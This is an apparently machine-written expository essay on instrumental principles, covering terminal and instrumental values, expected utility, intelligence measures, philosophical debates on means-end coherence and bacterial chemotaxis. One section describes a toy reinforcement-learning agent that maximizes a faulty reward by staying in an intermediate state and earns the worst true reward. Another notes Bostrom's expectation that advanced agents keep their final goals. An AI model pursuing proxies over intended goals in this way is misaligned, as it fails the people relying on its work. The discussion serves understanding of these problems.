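# Instrumental principles in intelligent agents: how encoded subgoals bring the world closer to what an agent values

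## Terminal values, instrumental values and the gap between them

An agent can seldom bring about a state of the world it values with a single action. A person who wants chocolate may have to find their keys, start the car and drive to a shop. An instrumental principle is anything encoded in an agent that selects actions based on what they tend to lead to: a subgoal, a rule of thumb, a drive such as hunger, or a learned estimate of how promising a situation is. These principles can bring the world closer to what the agent values, but poor ones waste effort or make things worse. Philosophy, biology, decision theory and artificial intelligence all study such principles, and the term in this sense doesn't belong to any one field. Philosophers often use "the instrumental principle" more narrowly for the norm that whoever intends an end should intend the means they believe necessary, also called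 means-end coherence.

Most of the vocabulary comes from decision theory and from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies agents learning from reward. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, whether a person, an animal or a program. A state is the condition of those surroundings at a moment, an action is a choice open to the agent in that state, and an outcome is how things turn out. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. Reward is a number the agent receives at each step, and the agent's task is to collect as much reward as it can. A value function estimates the total future reward the agent can collect from each state.

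*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes a game in which a player tosses two 50-cent coins each round, guesses how many will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the policy "always guess one" wins half the time and "always guess two" wins a quarter of the time. With ten rounds left, the player can therefore expect to win $5 under the first policy and $2.50 under the second. If the coins are biased, the best policy may change, and a player who keeps count of the results can notice.

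### Expected utility and the gap

Terminal value is what an agent values for its own sake. Instrumental value is the worth a state or action has because of what it tends to lead to. In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky points out that English speakers use the same verb for both, as when they "want" to give a sister penicillin and "want" to save her life. They want to give her the penicillin only because they expect it to cure her pneumonia, and would fight just as hard to keep it from her if they expected it to kill her.

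It is tempting to define a terminal value as something an agent wants whatever its consequences, but Yudkowsky shows that this fails. If saving the sister would somehow cause a black hole to swallow the Earth, her sibling would withhold the drug, and her life would still not be a mere means to anything. His repair is to leave English behind and write down a decision procedure with four parts: a list of outcomes, a list of actions, a utility function that gives each outcome a number, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The expected utility of an action is then

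EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome | action)

and the agent picks the action with the highest total. Let the sister's survival have utility 1 and her death utility 0. With penicillin she lives with probability 0.9, and without it with probability 0.3:

EU(penicillin) = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9

EU(no penicillin) = 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.7 = 0.3

An agent assigns utility to outcomes and expected utility to actions, and its utility function contains all of its terminal values. This resolves the black hole puzzle, because "she recovers and then the Earth disappears" is another outcome, with a very low utility.

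The gap is how far the actual or expected state of the world falls short of the valued one. The best outcome here has utility 1. The expected shortfall is 0.7 without penicillin and 0.1 with it, so the drug closes six-sevenths of the gap. This fraction is safer to quote than the raw difference of 0.6 because the units are arbitrary. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a utility function has meaning only through the preferences it expresses, and that stretching or shifting the scale doesn't change those preferences. On a scale from 0 to 100, the drug cuts the gap from 70 to 10, which is still a reduction of six-sevenths. If an agent only has a target to reach, the number of steps remaining is a cruder measure of the gap.

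The gap is usually in the world rather than in the agent's mind. A mother looking after her son, for example, wants him to be well. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher who insists that she really wants the belief that he is well. Her choice does come from a mental state, since she has to imagine her son alive in order to aim for that outcome, but she is imagining a living son, not her own belief. If she valued only the belief, a convincing lie would close the gap as well as a rescue would.

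### Where instrumental value comes from

The penicillin calculation contains no instrumental values, because its formula links actions directly to outcomes without representing the events in between. Yudkowsky illustrates this with someone throwing a rock at an apple. The throw is the action, the apple on the ground is the outcome, and the formula leaves out the rock's flight and the shaking branch. An agent with unlimited computing power could make every decision this way, without subgoals.

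Real agents cannot evaluate every possible plan, because plans have many steps. With ten options at each of twenty steps, there are 10^20 possible plans, and the bare formula requires evaluating each one separately. A human planner automatically rejects every plan that begins with shooting oneself in the foot, but the formula provides no way to rule out those plans as a group.

Instrumental values come back once the agent represents how events cause other events. Suppose some state B tends to lead to the desired state C, however B came about. Then the agent can search separately for a way to reach B and a way to get from B to C. If B lies halfway along the twenty-step plan, the two searches together cover 2 × 10^10 possibilities, five billion times fewer than before. B now has instrumental value, while C may have terminal value or may itself be a step toward something else. Yudkowsky describes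 instrumental value in this setting as "purely an aid to the efficient computation of plans".

Instrumental value therefore depends on factual beliefs. Someone who came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia would reverse their view of the drug without caring any less about their sister. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the expected utilities but leaves the utility function unchanged. In the trip for chocolate, a whole chain of subgoals depends on such beliefs. The keys are useful because they open the car, the car because it goes to the supermarket, and the supermarket because it sells chocolate. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's stock, all three lose that value at once, though nothing has happened to the keys or the car. The person still wants chocolate, so in Yudkowsky's example they take the keys back out of their pocket and order a chocolate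 pizza. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, expects advanced artificial agents to follow the same pattern, routinely revising their subgoals in light of new information while having reason to keep their final goals.

A subgoal can also fail in particular cases. Getting into the car normally helps with getting chocolate, but nobody would get in by ripping off the door with a steam shovel. Yudkowsky calls instrumental value a "leaky abstraction", a programmers' term for a simplification that works until a detail it hides matters. The stored judgement "being in the car is good" summarizes the usual ways of getting in, so the agent has to recalculate the expected utility when considering an unusual one.

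Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, explain what the steam shovel implies. Imagine a cook who cares only about baking one chocolate cake. The cook does not mind if the oven melts after the cake is done, but if it melts while the cook is out buying cocoa powder, the cook cannot bake the cake. The goal of getting cocoa therefore comes with limits that the goal of baking the cake does not, such as not smashing the eggs or ruining the oven along the way. These limits exist because the cocoa is for the cake, so an agent that stored only "get cocoa", without its purpose, would lose them.

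Adding up the instrumental values of achieved subgoals counts the same good several times. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* describes terminal value as something one can usually judge at a single event, and instrumental value as dependent on the event's future. When someone drives to a shop for a bar of chocolate, having the keys, sitting in the car and arriving at the shop may each be worth nearly one bar, but the trip still yields only one.

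### What goes wrong when means become ends

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the distinction, which makes it easy to calculate the harm from confusing the two kinds of goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) match terminal goals with reward and instrumental goals with value. A state can have zero or even negative reward and still have a high value because of what comes after it. They then suppose that an agent learns from a slightly wrong reward function, which gives a small reward for instrumental goals.

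Their example has three states. The common state gives a reward of 0 and takes a long time to leave. The intermediate state gives a reward of −1 per step, and the agent can stay there indefinitely. The goal state gives a large reward, after which the agent returns to the common state. Suppose leaving the common state takes 100 steps on average and the goal's reward is 100. Cycling through the three states then earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 a step. Now suppose the faulty reward function gives 5 for each step in the intermediate state. Under that function, staying there earns 5 a step and cycling earns about 1.03, so an agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays there forever. Its true reward averages −1 a step, the worst average that any policy in the example can produce.

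Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their own small example, and they expect trouble mainly where the valued state is hard to revisit and the means are easy to stay in. The error is still easy to make. Suppose an AI assistant watches Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste, or she may dislike it and be thinking of her health. In the second case, an assistant that treats the vegetables as an end in themselves will cook more of them, when a healthier ice cream would have helped her. A common method of learning rewards from people's choices cannot distinguish the two cases, because it assumes that people choose only for immediate reward.

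### Explicit and implicit encoding

An agent encodes a principle explicitly when it stores a representation of the state it is pursuing and chooses its actions by combining that representation with what it knows. In Abel and Ho's example, a runner who wants to avoid injury starts stretching just from learning that regular stretching helps. Psychologists test for this kind of encoding in animals by changing the value of an outcome. For example, a rat learns where to find water in a maze, and the experimenter then moves the water. If the rat stops going to the old spot with minimal training, that is evidence for a stored goal. If it keeps going, the behaviour looks more like a habit.

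The encoding is implicit when a rule, drive or estimate picks useful actions without representing what they are useful for. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* mentions a simple chess program that tries to maximize the value of its pieces three turns ahead. The program need not represent winning, but maximizing material helps it win because the side with more material usually wins. Material is a proxy, a quantity that usually but not always goes with the terminal value, and such a program will not make a sacrifice that loses material over three turns but wins the game on the fifth.

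With implicit encoding, it is often unclear whose terminal value is involved. The programmer wanted the chess program to win, but it is a stretch to say that the program wanted to. The Alignment Forum entry warns that the concept of a terminal value is not useful for every AI system. In such cases, it is safer to ask what the process that shaped the agent was selecting for. The line between explicit and implicit encoding is also blurry, since a planner with an explicit goal may use a learned value function to decide which plans to examine further.

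The difference matters most when a principle stops working. An agent with an explicit goal can look ahead and check whether the subgoal still leads there. An agent that has only the principle cannot, so the correction has to come from further learning, a designer or natural selection. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's essay notes that checking requires a terminal goal to check against, and takes more work when an agent pursues several subgoals in parallel. The commenter suggests instead restricting the agent to local, reversible changes, so that a badly chosen subgoal does limited damage.

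### What makes a principle intelligent

A principle is more intelligent the more reliably it closes the gap, the more situations it works in, the less effort it takes, and the more readily the agent drops it when it stops working. These qualities can conflict. "Drive to the usual supermarket" takes almost no thought and works on nearly every day of the year, while "Find out who has chocolate, then go to the nearest" takes a few phone calls each time but also works after an earthquake. Which one is better depends on how often earthquakes happen and how tiresome the calls are.

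We can measure an agent's reliability even if its preferences only rank outcomes and don't assign them utilities. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky (2008) proposes counting the possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent got. If only ten of a thousand possible outcomes rank that high, the agent's outcome is in the top 1 percent. A smaller percentage means the agent steered more strongly toward what it prefers.

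Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", and argues that almost any level of it could go with almost any final goal. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future suffering in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to suffering on future Tuesdays. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may make him irrational, but he could still be excellent at arranging his life so that the agony falls on Tuesdays.

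Legg and Hutter turn a similar idea into a formula. After going through psychologists' definitions of intelligence, they settle on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their score for a policy π is

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ, scaled so that it is at most 1 in any environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment on a chosen universal computer, so it measures how complex the environment is. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about a thousandth and a 20-bit environment about a millionth. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have equal weight, and Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor to favour the simple ones.

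They average over environments because success in a single one can be luck. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?". Whoever answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is saying yes every time, but in this game a player who says yes in that round is shot. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and live. Across all the environments that begin the same way, however, following the pattern works better, so an average score over them favours the policy that follows it. Averaging reduces the role of luck but doesn't quite remove it. Hibbard (2008) points out in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that a lucky first move in a very simple environment can count for more than good choices in a very hard one.

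The score strongly favors breadth. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a crude learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward, because Deep Blue plays superbly in one environment of small weight and is useless elsewhere. The score also favors looking ahead. In another example, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. Sliding down then gives sixteen times the reward that resting in that cycle would. An agent that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom, apart from occasional random moves, while one that looks two rewards ahead climbs, because being at the top has instrumental value. The score ignores the resources an agent uses, so a gigantic look-up table that chose the same actions as an elegant algorithm would get the same score, which Legg and Hutter openly accept.

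The weak point is the weights, which depend on the choice of universal computer. Legg and Hutter concede that this choice can change the ranking of agents, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple computers. Hibbard shows that the effect can be large if the choice is unrestricted. For any environment, one can build a computer on which the one-bit program "1" produces that environment, while the programs for all others must start with a long run of zeros. The favoured environment then has weight one half, all the others together have almost none, and an agent's score is roughly half its success in the favoured environment. Leike and Hutter (2015) go further in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. AIXI is an idealized agent that gets the maximum score by construction when the score uses the same computer as the agent. They prove that AIXI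 can score close to the minimum when the score uses a different computer, and that for a suitable computer the policy "do nothing" scores close to the maximum.

Even with a sensible computer, the preference for simple environments can be disputed. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments take more than 100 bits to describe, yet performance in the rest determines nearly the whole score. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious foundation for believing that simpler environments are more likely to be the real one.

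Decision theory offers one comparison that needs no weights, which is dominance. Dominitz and Manski explain that one action dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one, and there is little dispute that an agent should discard dominated actions. Leike and Hutter prove, however, that no policy dominates any other across all computable environments, because for every pair, some environment rewards the first policy for acting differently and punishes the second. A claim that one principle is more intelligent than another must therefore refer to a narrower range of environments, such as those the agent is likely to meet.

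## A person with a plan: what instrumental rationality requires

A woman intends to be in Alaska on Friday to start a job. She believes that she will get there only if she flies, and that she will have a seat only if she decides now to book one, because the last few are selling fast. She can afford the ticket and doesn't mind flying. Yet she doesn't intend to book a seat, even though she still intends to be there on Friday. Her intention is an explicitly encoded instrumental principle, since she represents both the end and the means, but it isn't bringing her any closer to Alaska.

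### Means-end coherence

The woman violates means-end coherence, which in its rough version requires people to intend the means they believe necessary to their ends. Broome (2005), in *Have We Reason to Do as Rationality Requires?*, makes it exact. Lightly reworded, his formula is:

Rationality requires of a person that, if at time t she intends E, believes that E will happen only if M does, and believes that M will happen only if she intends M at t, then she intends M at t.

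The clauses exclude people who are not being irrational. Suppose the woman believes that a ship would also get her there by Friday. Flying is then a sufficient means but not a necessary one. She can refuse to fly without incoherence, because she may intend to go by sea (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Instrumental Rationality*, 2013). A person also need not intend a means that will happen anyway. In Broome's example, the Queen intends to catch a plane at 10.00 and believes that this requires being awake at 6.00. She will be up at 5.00 to feed the corgis, so she need not also intend to be awake at 6.00. Similarly, a dentist can believe that pulling a tooth is bound to hurt without intending the pain, though she must intend to use her instruments.

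A person can also be rational without yet intending every step her plan requires. A new doctoral student knows that she will eventually have to submit the final paperwork, but she need not intend to yet if she trusts herself to do it when the dissertation is finished. Raz (2005), in *Instrumental Rationality*, adds similar cases. He has decided to visit a friend in Covent Garden tonight and hasn't thought about whether to take a bus or a taxi. Someone else intends to retire to the seaside in twenty years, but drops the idea after ten without ever considering how to do it. A smoker believes that stopping outright is the only method that will work, and is still working up the nerve.

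Raz directs these cases at the rough version of the norm. They don't seem to count against the exact formula, because none of these people believes that the intention has to exist already. But the cases show that people seldom violate the exact formula, since most people who have no intention about the means don't need one yet.

The case is harder when someone's beliefs fall short of certainty. A man believes he will arrive on time only if he steals his neighbour's car, which he refuses to do, but he sees a tiny chance of making it by bicycle. Some philosophers think he can rationally intend to arrive on time. The encyclopedia suggests instead that arriving on time may be his goal but not his intention.

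### Intentions as partial plans

An agent with unlimited time could do without intentions and subgoals and work out the best action afresh at every moment. Pollock calculates in *Evaluative Cognition* that if only 300 yes-or-no facts about the world mattered to a decision, a complete policy would have to prescribe an action for each of 2^300 states, or about 10^90. By the estimate he uses, the universe contains only 10^78 elementary particles. A real agent therefore has to pick out a few features of the world to change and look for plans that change them.

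*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes how intentions help an agent who has limited time to deliberate. It draws on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning; his co-authors worked in artificial intelligence. The longer an agent deliberates, the more likely the world is to change in ways that undermine her deliberation. Bratman, Israel and Pollack therefore propose that she commit herself to plans that are partial and fairly stable.

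A plan can be partial by leaving some hours of the day open, or by settling an end and leaving the means for later. For example, someone may decide to buy a book today without deciding which route to take to the shop or which credit card to use. This makes sense because she can't foresee everything, and much of the work of planning the distant future in detail would be wasted. Stability means that she does not reopen the decision without cause, since a plan she reconsidered every few minutes would save her no thought.

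Once the woman has decided to go to Alaska, that intention shapes her later thinking in three ways. It gives her the problem of how to get there by Friday. It rules out options that conflict with it, such as dinner in Seattle that evening. It also lets her assume she will be in Alaska when she makes other decisions, such as agreeing to view an apartment in Anchorage on Saturday.

Bratman and colleagues turn this into a design for an agent. A means-end reasoner takes each partial plan and proposes ways to complete it. A separate component proposes options when the surroundings change, such as when an unexpected opportunity or threat appears. A compatibility filter then discards any options from either source that conflict with existing plans. The agent weighs the remaining options, and its choice becomes a new intention within the larger plan. The agent may look for means whenever it likes,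 as long as it does so before the plan would become means-end incoherent.

The filter is useful only if it takes much less computation than deliberation. It might check only whether two actions overlap in time and place. Such a filter will let through some options that conflict with the plan and block some that don't. Leaving a plan's details open also keeps more options compatible with it. A plan to spend all one's cash at lunch conflicts with a plan to buy a book with cash, but not with a plan to buy the book, since one could pay by card.

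Some events should override the filter. If the woman's father has a heart attack on Wednesday, she ought to consider staying at home even though it conflicts with her plan. The design therefore includes an override, a list of conditions under which the agent reopens a plan and weighs it against the conflicting option. She may still keep the plan. She will waste time reconsidering plans she then keeps if the override is too sensitive, and miss options she would have chosen on reflection if it is not sensitive enough. How well an intention brings the world closer to what she values depends partly on this sensitivity, and the best level depends on how often her surroundings produce surprises worth acting on.

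### How reasons pass from ends to means

Coherence concerns only how a person's attitudes fit together. A madman is coherent if he intends to start a nuclear war, knows that pressing a certain button will start it, and therefore intends to press the button. Whether a person has good reason to take the means to an end is a separate question. The natural answer is that a reason to pursue the end gives them a reason to take the means, but it is surprisingly hard to explain how.

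If you ought to achieve an end, it doesn't follow that you ought to take every means sufficient for it. Suppose the woman ought to take the job in Alaska, and she can either fly there or travel free on a merchant ship. Flying is sufficient, but she plainly ought not to fly, because the flight costs more than she would earn.

Perhaps she has some reason to fly, but the cost outweighs it. Broome rejects this weaker principle with an example. You have a reason to avoid being hungry this afternoon, and you could do so by eating the lunch in front of you or by killing yourself. He thinks you obviously have no reason at all to kill yourself. Raz disagrees, because reasons against an action, however strong, don't show that there is no reason for it. He suspects that saying you have such a reason sounds absurd because people mention a reason only when it carries some weight. To test this, he imagines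 that your only reason to stay alive is to water a flower this evening, and that the flower would then live another two days at most. In that case, it is less clear that avoiding hunger gives you no reason to kill yourself.

Necessary means look safer, since without them the end is out of reach. The standard problem case is Professor Procrastinate. A journal invites him to review a book, and he ought to review it. To do so he must accept the invitation, but if he accepts he will almost certainly never write the review. Should he accept? Suppose a finished review is worth 10, and an accepted review that never arrives costs 4, because the editor stops looking for anyone else. If Procrastinate has a 10 percent chance of finishing, accepting is worth

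0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 4 = −2.6

For a colleague with a 90 percent chance, it is worth 8.6, so a necessary means that is a bad bet for one of them is a good bet for the other, even though they have the same end.

The philosopher Benjamin Kiesewetter objects that, on this verdict, Procrastinate cannot do everything he ought to do, because he ought to accept and write the review but also ought to decline. One could avoid this by holding that he ought to accept and ought to write, but that would be little help to the editor, who needs to know what he will do.

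A chain of steps can also defeat the purpose it started from, even when each step looks fine. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Ryan Millsap, Kenny is preparing a display about Marie Antoinette, for which he has reason to bake both bread and a cake. He therefore has reason to bake a loaf, and one way to do that is to bake a giant loaf. But a giant loaf would use all the flour, leaving none for the cake. Early planning programs had a similar problem with subgoals that undid one another.

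Chaining leads to absurd conclusions if reasons pass without restriction to both necessary and sufficient means. If the woman goes to Alaska, then it is true that she either goes to Alaska or burns her house down. Making that "either/or" statement true is therefore necessary for going to Alaska, and burning her house down is sufficient to make it true. Her reason to go to Alaska would then give her a reason to burn her house down.

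Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, avoids several of these problems by attaching reasons to whole plans. Someone with an undefeated reason to do something (one that no competing reason outweighs) has reason to carry out any one of the plans that would make it possible. She has reason to take a single step only as part of a plan she is pursuing, and only while that plan still has a reasonable chance of working. No workable plan for Kenny's display includes the giant loaf, and Procrastinate's plan fails because he is so unlikely to finish it.

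Raz's principle also applies to people who don't have the relevant end. He imagines Annabel, who cares only about her career and not about feeding her two-year-old. She has a reason to feed the child, so it would be odd to say she has no reason to buy food.

### Why incoherence is a fault

Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. On a narrow-scope reading of means-end coherence, that intention and belief together require him to intend the killing. If rational requirements tell us what we ought to do, then he ought to intend it. This is absurd, and philosophers call the mistake bootstrapping, because the ruler would have created a reason for murder just by adopting a goal.

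The wide-scope reading applies the requirement to the whole combination of intentions and beliefs. The ruler must give up the intention to stay in power, revise his belief, or intend the killing, and the norm does not favour the last option. Likewise, the woman can cancel her trip, find out about the ship, or book the flight. Broome's formula is wide-scope, which is why "rationality requires" stands outside the whole conditional.

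Raz argues that this doesn't solve the problem if the requirement also gives people reasons. Suppose the ruler has a reason to either drop his goal or kill his rival. Killing his rival would satisfy that reason, so he has a reason to kill him. Broome rejects this inference and compares it to a known fallacy about necessity. Necessarily, if Anna is in Anchorage, she is in Alaska. Anna is in Anchorage, but it doesn't follow that she is necessarily in Alaska. Likewise, a reason to satisfy a conditional need not be a reason to satisfy its second half. Broome's criticism shows that Raz needs a further argument, but it doesn't show that rationality gives us reasons. Broome earlier wrote as though rationality does give us reasons, but he now calls that careless and regards the question as open.

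The encyclopedia describes three attempts to say what reasons coherence gives us, if it gives any. Jonathan Way argues that incoherence is wasteful, because someone who intends an end but not the means goes on monitoring her progress and looking out for opportunities to no purpose. Bratman argues in later work that we have reason to govern our own lives, and that each case of incoherence is a failure to do so. Alex Worsnip argues that we have reason to treat incoherent combinations as off-limits when deciding what to do, simply because it is fitting to deliberate that way.

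Niko Kolodny denies that there is any reason to be coherent as such. On his account, when we tell the woman she is being irrational, we are pointing out what she already thinks she has reason to do, such as book the flight. The norm seems to have authority over her because those beliefs do. But people can also become more coherent by acting against their beliefs about what they have reason to do. Suppose someone knows she ought to give up her intention to kill her boss, but instead forms the intention to poison the office coffee, which she believes is the only way to do it. She is acting against her own judgement and every good reason, yet she has fixed the mismatch between her end and her means, and Kolodny's account has difficulty explaining what she got right.

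Ordinary choices between equally good options count against another proposal, that an incoherent person always has some particular attitude she ought not to have, so that the incoherence itself needs no explanation. Suppose a shopper intends to take the left-hand of two identical cans of beans, knows that she must reach left to do so, and does not intend to reach left. It is fine to intend to take the left can, and fine not to intend to reach left, since the right can is just as good. Her belief is true, so only the combination is wrong. *Intentions, Akrasia, and Mere Permissibility* reaches the same general conclusion, that people can be means-end incoherent "without going wrong in any more specific way", and takes this as strong support for a wide-scope requirement.

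Raz himself explains incoherence as a defect in how the agent functions. He describes a woman who has resolved to buy a car, knows she must make an offer, and cheerfully says she never intends to make one. Whether or not the car is worth buying, something is wrong with her ability to carry out decisions. A person with this defect is less likely to achieve her ends, whatever they are. But if one of her ends is bad, the defect may do good on that occasion, and she then has no reason to correct it. Raz adds that the defect is not specific to means and ends. The weakness of will that stops a teacher from commenting on essays can also stop her from caring about teaching well. This is why he calls instrumental rationality a myth.

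This explanation fits well with the planning theory, which also judges how agents handle their intentions by how well it serves them over many decisions. The usual objection is that people who notice their own incoherence feel they must do something about it now, whereas being rated a poor agent doesn't seem to require them to do anything. Raz can accept that people feel this way and deny that the feeling always reflects a real reason to act.

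Cognitivists, in Brunero's sense (*Cognitivism about Practical Rationality*), trace the fault to a person's beliefs. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, assumes that anyone who intends to do something believes it is possible, so the woman believes she can reach Alaska on Friday. She also believes she can do so only if she intends to book, and if she is minimally self-aware, she knows she doesn't intend to. These three beliefs cannot all be true, so she would be committing the more familiar fault of holding inconsistent beliefs. Raz denies that holding inconsistent beliefs is wrong in itself, since learning that some beliefs conflict doesn't show which to give up.

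Wallace's argument also depends on the traveller knowing what she intends. If she wrongly thinks she intends to book, perhaps because she did intend to last week, her beliefs are consistent even though she hasn't booked the flight. Some cognitivists reply that being wrong about one's own intentions is also irrational, but a belief is not usually incoherent just because it is false. Raz adds that a false belief that something is possible normally does harm by leading people to waste effort on it, but the incoherent person makes no effort. If the false belief were the whole problem, not acting on it would count in her favour.

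### Hume, Kant and Korsgaard

Many philosophers who think that instrumental rationality is the only kind of practical rationality trace the idea to David Hume. He wrote in the *Treatise* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger. But his view of means was more radical than his followers'. He held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that only beliefs can be true or false. If a driver heads for Memphis on a road that doesn't go there, strictly speaking his belief about the road can be contrary to reason, but not his intention to stay on it.

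The best reply to Hume is a case from Broome that involves no false belief. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. To be consistent, Hume must say either that this cannot happen or that the man is not irrational. The driver poses the opposite problem for Hume. He has a false belief, but his intentions fit his beliefs perfectly, and he may have had good evidence about the road.

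Immanuel Kant locates the fault of not taking the necessary means to one's end in the will. In the *Groundwork*, he claims that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means in their power, so far as reason has decisive influence on their actions. Willing is stronger than wanting. A person can coherently want a BMW for years without intending to take the sort of job that would pay for it. Kant applied this instrumental requirement to good and bad ends alike, though he held that morality makes further demands. A poisoner who won't take the steps he thinks necessary to kill is as incoherent as a doctor who won't take the steps he thinks necessary to cure.

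Kant also calls the connection between willing the end and willing the means analytic, or true by the meanings of the words. The obvious objection is that this would make it impossible to will an end without willing the means, so no one would need a norm against doing so. The best defence is the proviso about reason's influence, which limits the claim to what a rational person wills. Kant's formula must also refer to the means a person believes necessary, because nobody is incoherent for overlooking a means she has never heard of.

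*The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (Korsgaard, 1997) develops the Kantian view into an argument that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone. Korsgaard argues that willing an end, unlike merely desiring it, "just is committing yourself to realizing the end". To make that commitment, a person must see the end as good in some way and think there is a reason to pursue it. So unless norms also direct people to adopt certain ends, no one is required to take the means to any end. She adds that people who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop them from pursuing their ends would never really will anything. Their desires would take turns controlling them, and there would be no agent over and above those desires.

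Both parts of the argument have drawn strong replies. Wallace notes that people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good. Someone who has given in to an urge she despises can still try to satisfy it coherently or incoherently, so the norm applies even where she has endorsed nothing. The point about agency applies only to someone who fails constantly. A person who forgets to book one flight is still an agent, so Korsgaard needs to explain why that one lapse is a fault.

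James Dreier defends the instrumentalist side with an argument modelled on Lewis Carroll's story about Achilles and the Tortoise. The Tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but won't draw the conclusion, and adding the rule of inference as another premise doesn't move him. Someone who has ends and beliefs about means but never connects them has a similar problem. Giving her the further end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because she would not take the means to that end either. Dreier concludes that people must accept the instrumental principle before they can respond to any reasons at all, and that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. But according to the encyclopedia, even if having a reason requires a capacity to connect means with ends, nothing follows about which reasons there are. The first half of the argument still implies that a person cannot encode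 means-end coherence only as one more goal, and that at some point it has to be a disposition that operates on her goals.

### What the norm leaves open

Checking her plan for means-end coherence can show the woman that a means is missing, but not which means would work. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason* describes the choice of means as a theoretical question, because it treats finding the right means as finding out what is the case. If she misreads the map and books a seat to the wrong airport, her intentions and beliefs fit together as well as if she had read it correctly, but she will not be at work on Friday. When a means is missing, she can also restore coherence by giving up the trip, which brings the world no closer to what she values.

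The norm also does not rank the means that would work. Broome mentions a further requirement to intend whatever means one believes is best, but that too starts from what the person already believes. Even a plan that is sure to reach its goal can be a bad one. In Pollock's example, someone wants a dish of vanilla ice cream, and a friend offers to provide it if he eats a dill pickle first. The plan would get him the ice cream, but he would enjoy it much less after the pickle. To see this, he has to know how pickles affect the taste of ice cream and evaluate the whole plan, including its side effects.

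## Bacteria and animals: evolved rules that stand in for survival

The human gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves toward the sugars and amino acids it can live on, a behaviour biologists call chemotaxis. It does this with no map, no stored picture of food and no way of steering. Unlike the woman bound for Alaska, who represents both her end and the means to it, the bacterium represents neither. Biologists have traced much of chemotaxis to particular proteins, so it is a good example of how an implicitly encoded principle works.

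### Runs, tumbles and a four-second memory

A cell of *E. coli* is about a thousandth of a millimetre wide and swims by rotating thin filaments called flagella. Berg (1988), in *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis*, describes its two kinds of movement, runs and tumbles. During a run, the flagella turn counterclockwise, bundle together and push the cell along a gently curved path. During a tumble, they turn clockwise and work separately, and the cell jerks about almost on the spot. Runs last about a second on average and tumbles about a tenth of a second. After each tumble, the cell sets off in a new, more or less random direction.

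The cell therefore controls only how soon it tumbles, not where it goes next. Receptors on its surface bind molecules of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. The cell in effect compares how much attractant it met in the last second with how much it met in the three seconds before that. If the recent level is higher, the cell becomes less likely to tumble. If the level has been falling gradually, the cell ignores the change and tumbles at its usual rate, which is why Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist".

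Suppose the concentration rises by one unit per second and every moment within each period counts equally. The average over the last second is half a unit below the present level, and the average over the three seconds before that is two and a half units below it. The difference is +2, so the cell keeps running. The difference is zero in a uniform solution, whatever its concentration.

This is enough to move the cell toward food. Suppose it swims only straight up or straight down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and its runs last on average 1.2 seconds going up and 1 second going down. One run in each direction carries it 24 micrometres up and 20 down. The two runs and their tumbles take 2.4 seconds, so the cell gains about 1.7 micrometres per second. Real cells swim at all angles, and random collisions with water molecules knock them off course, but Berg reports a simulation with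 these complications in which 100 cells drifted up the gradient at the same rate, about 8 percent of their swimming speed. At that rate a cell covers a millimetre, a thousand times its own width, in ten minutes.

A 1974 experiment shows how little information the cell has about where food is. Brown and Berg put cells in a uniform solution and used an enzyme to produce attractant everywhere at once. The cells made longer runs in every direction as conditions improved, although no direction was better than any other. A cell with a stored goal of reaching richer water would have had no reason to do this.

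The memory lies partly in the receptors. Enzymes slowly add chemical tags to the receptors and remove them, and mutants without these enzymes lose the part of the response that subtracts the earlier level. The timing also suits the cell. Few molecules arrive at any moment, so a longer average would be more accurate. But if the cell averaged for much longer than a second, it might tumble several times before it finished, and the result would apply to a direction it was no longer swimming in. Longer runs would not solve this, because collisions with water molecules can turn a cell by as much as 90 degrees within ten seconds.

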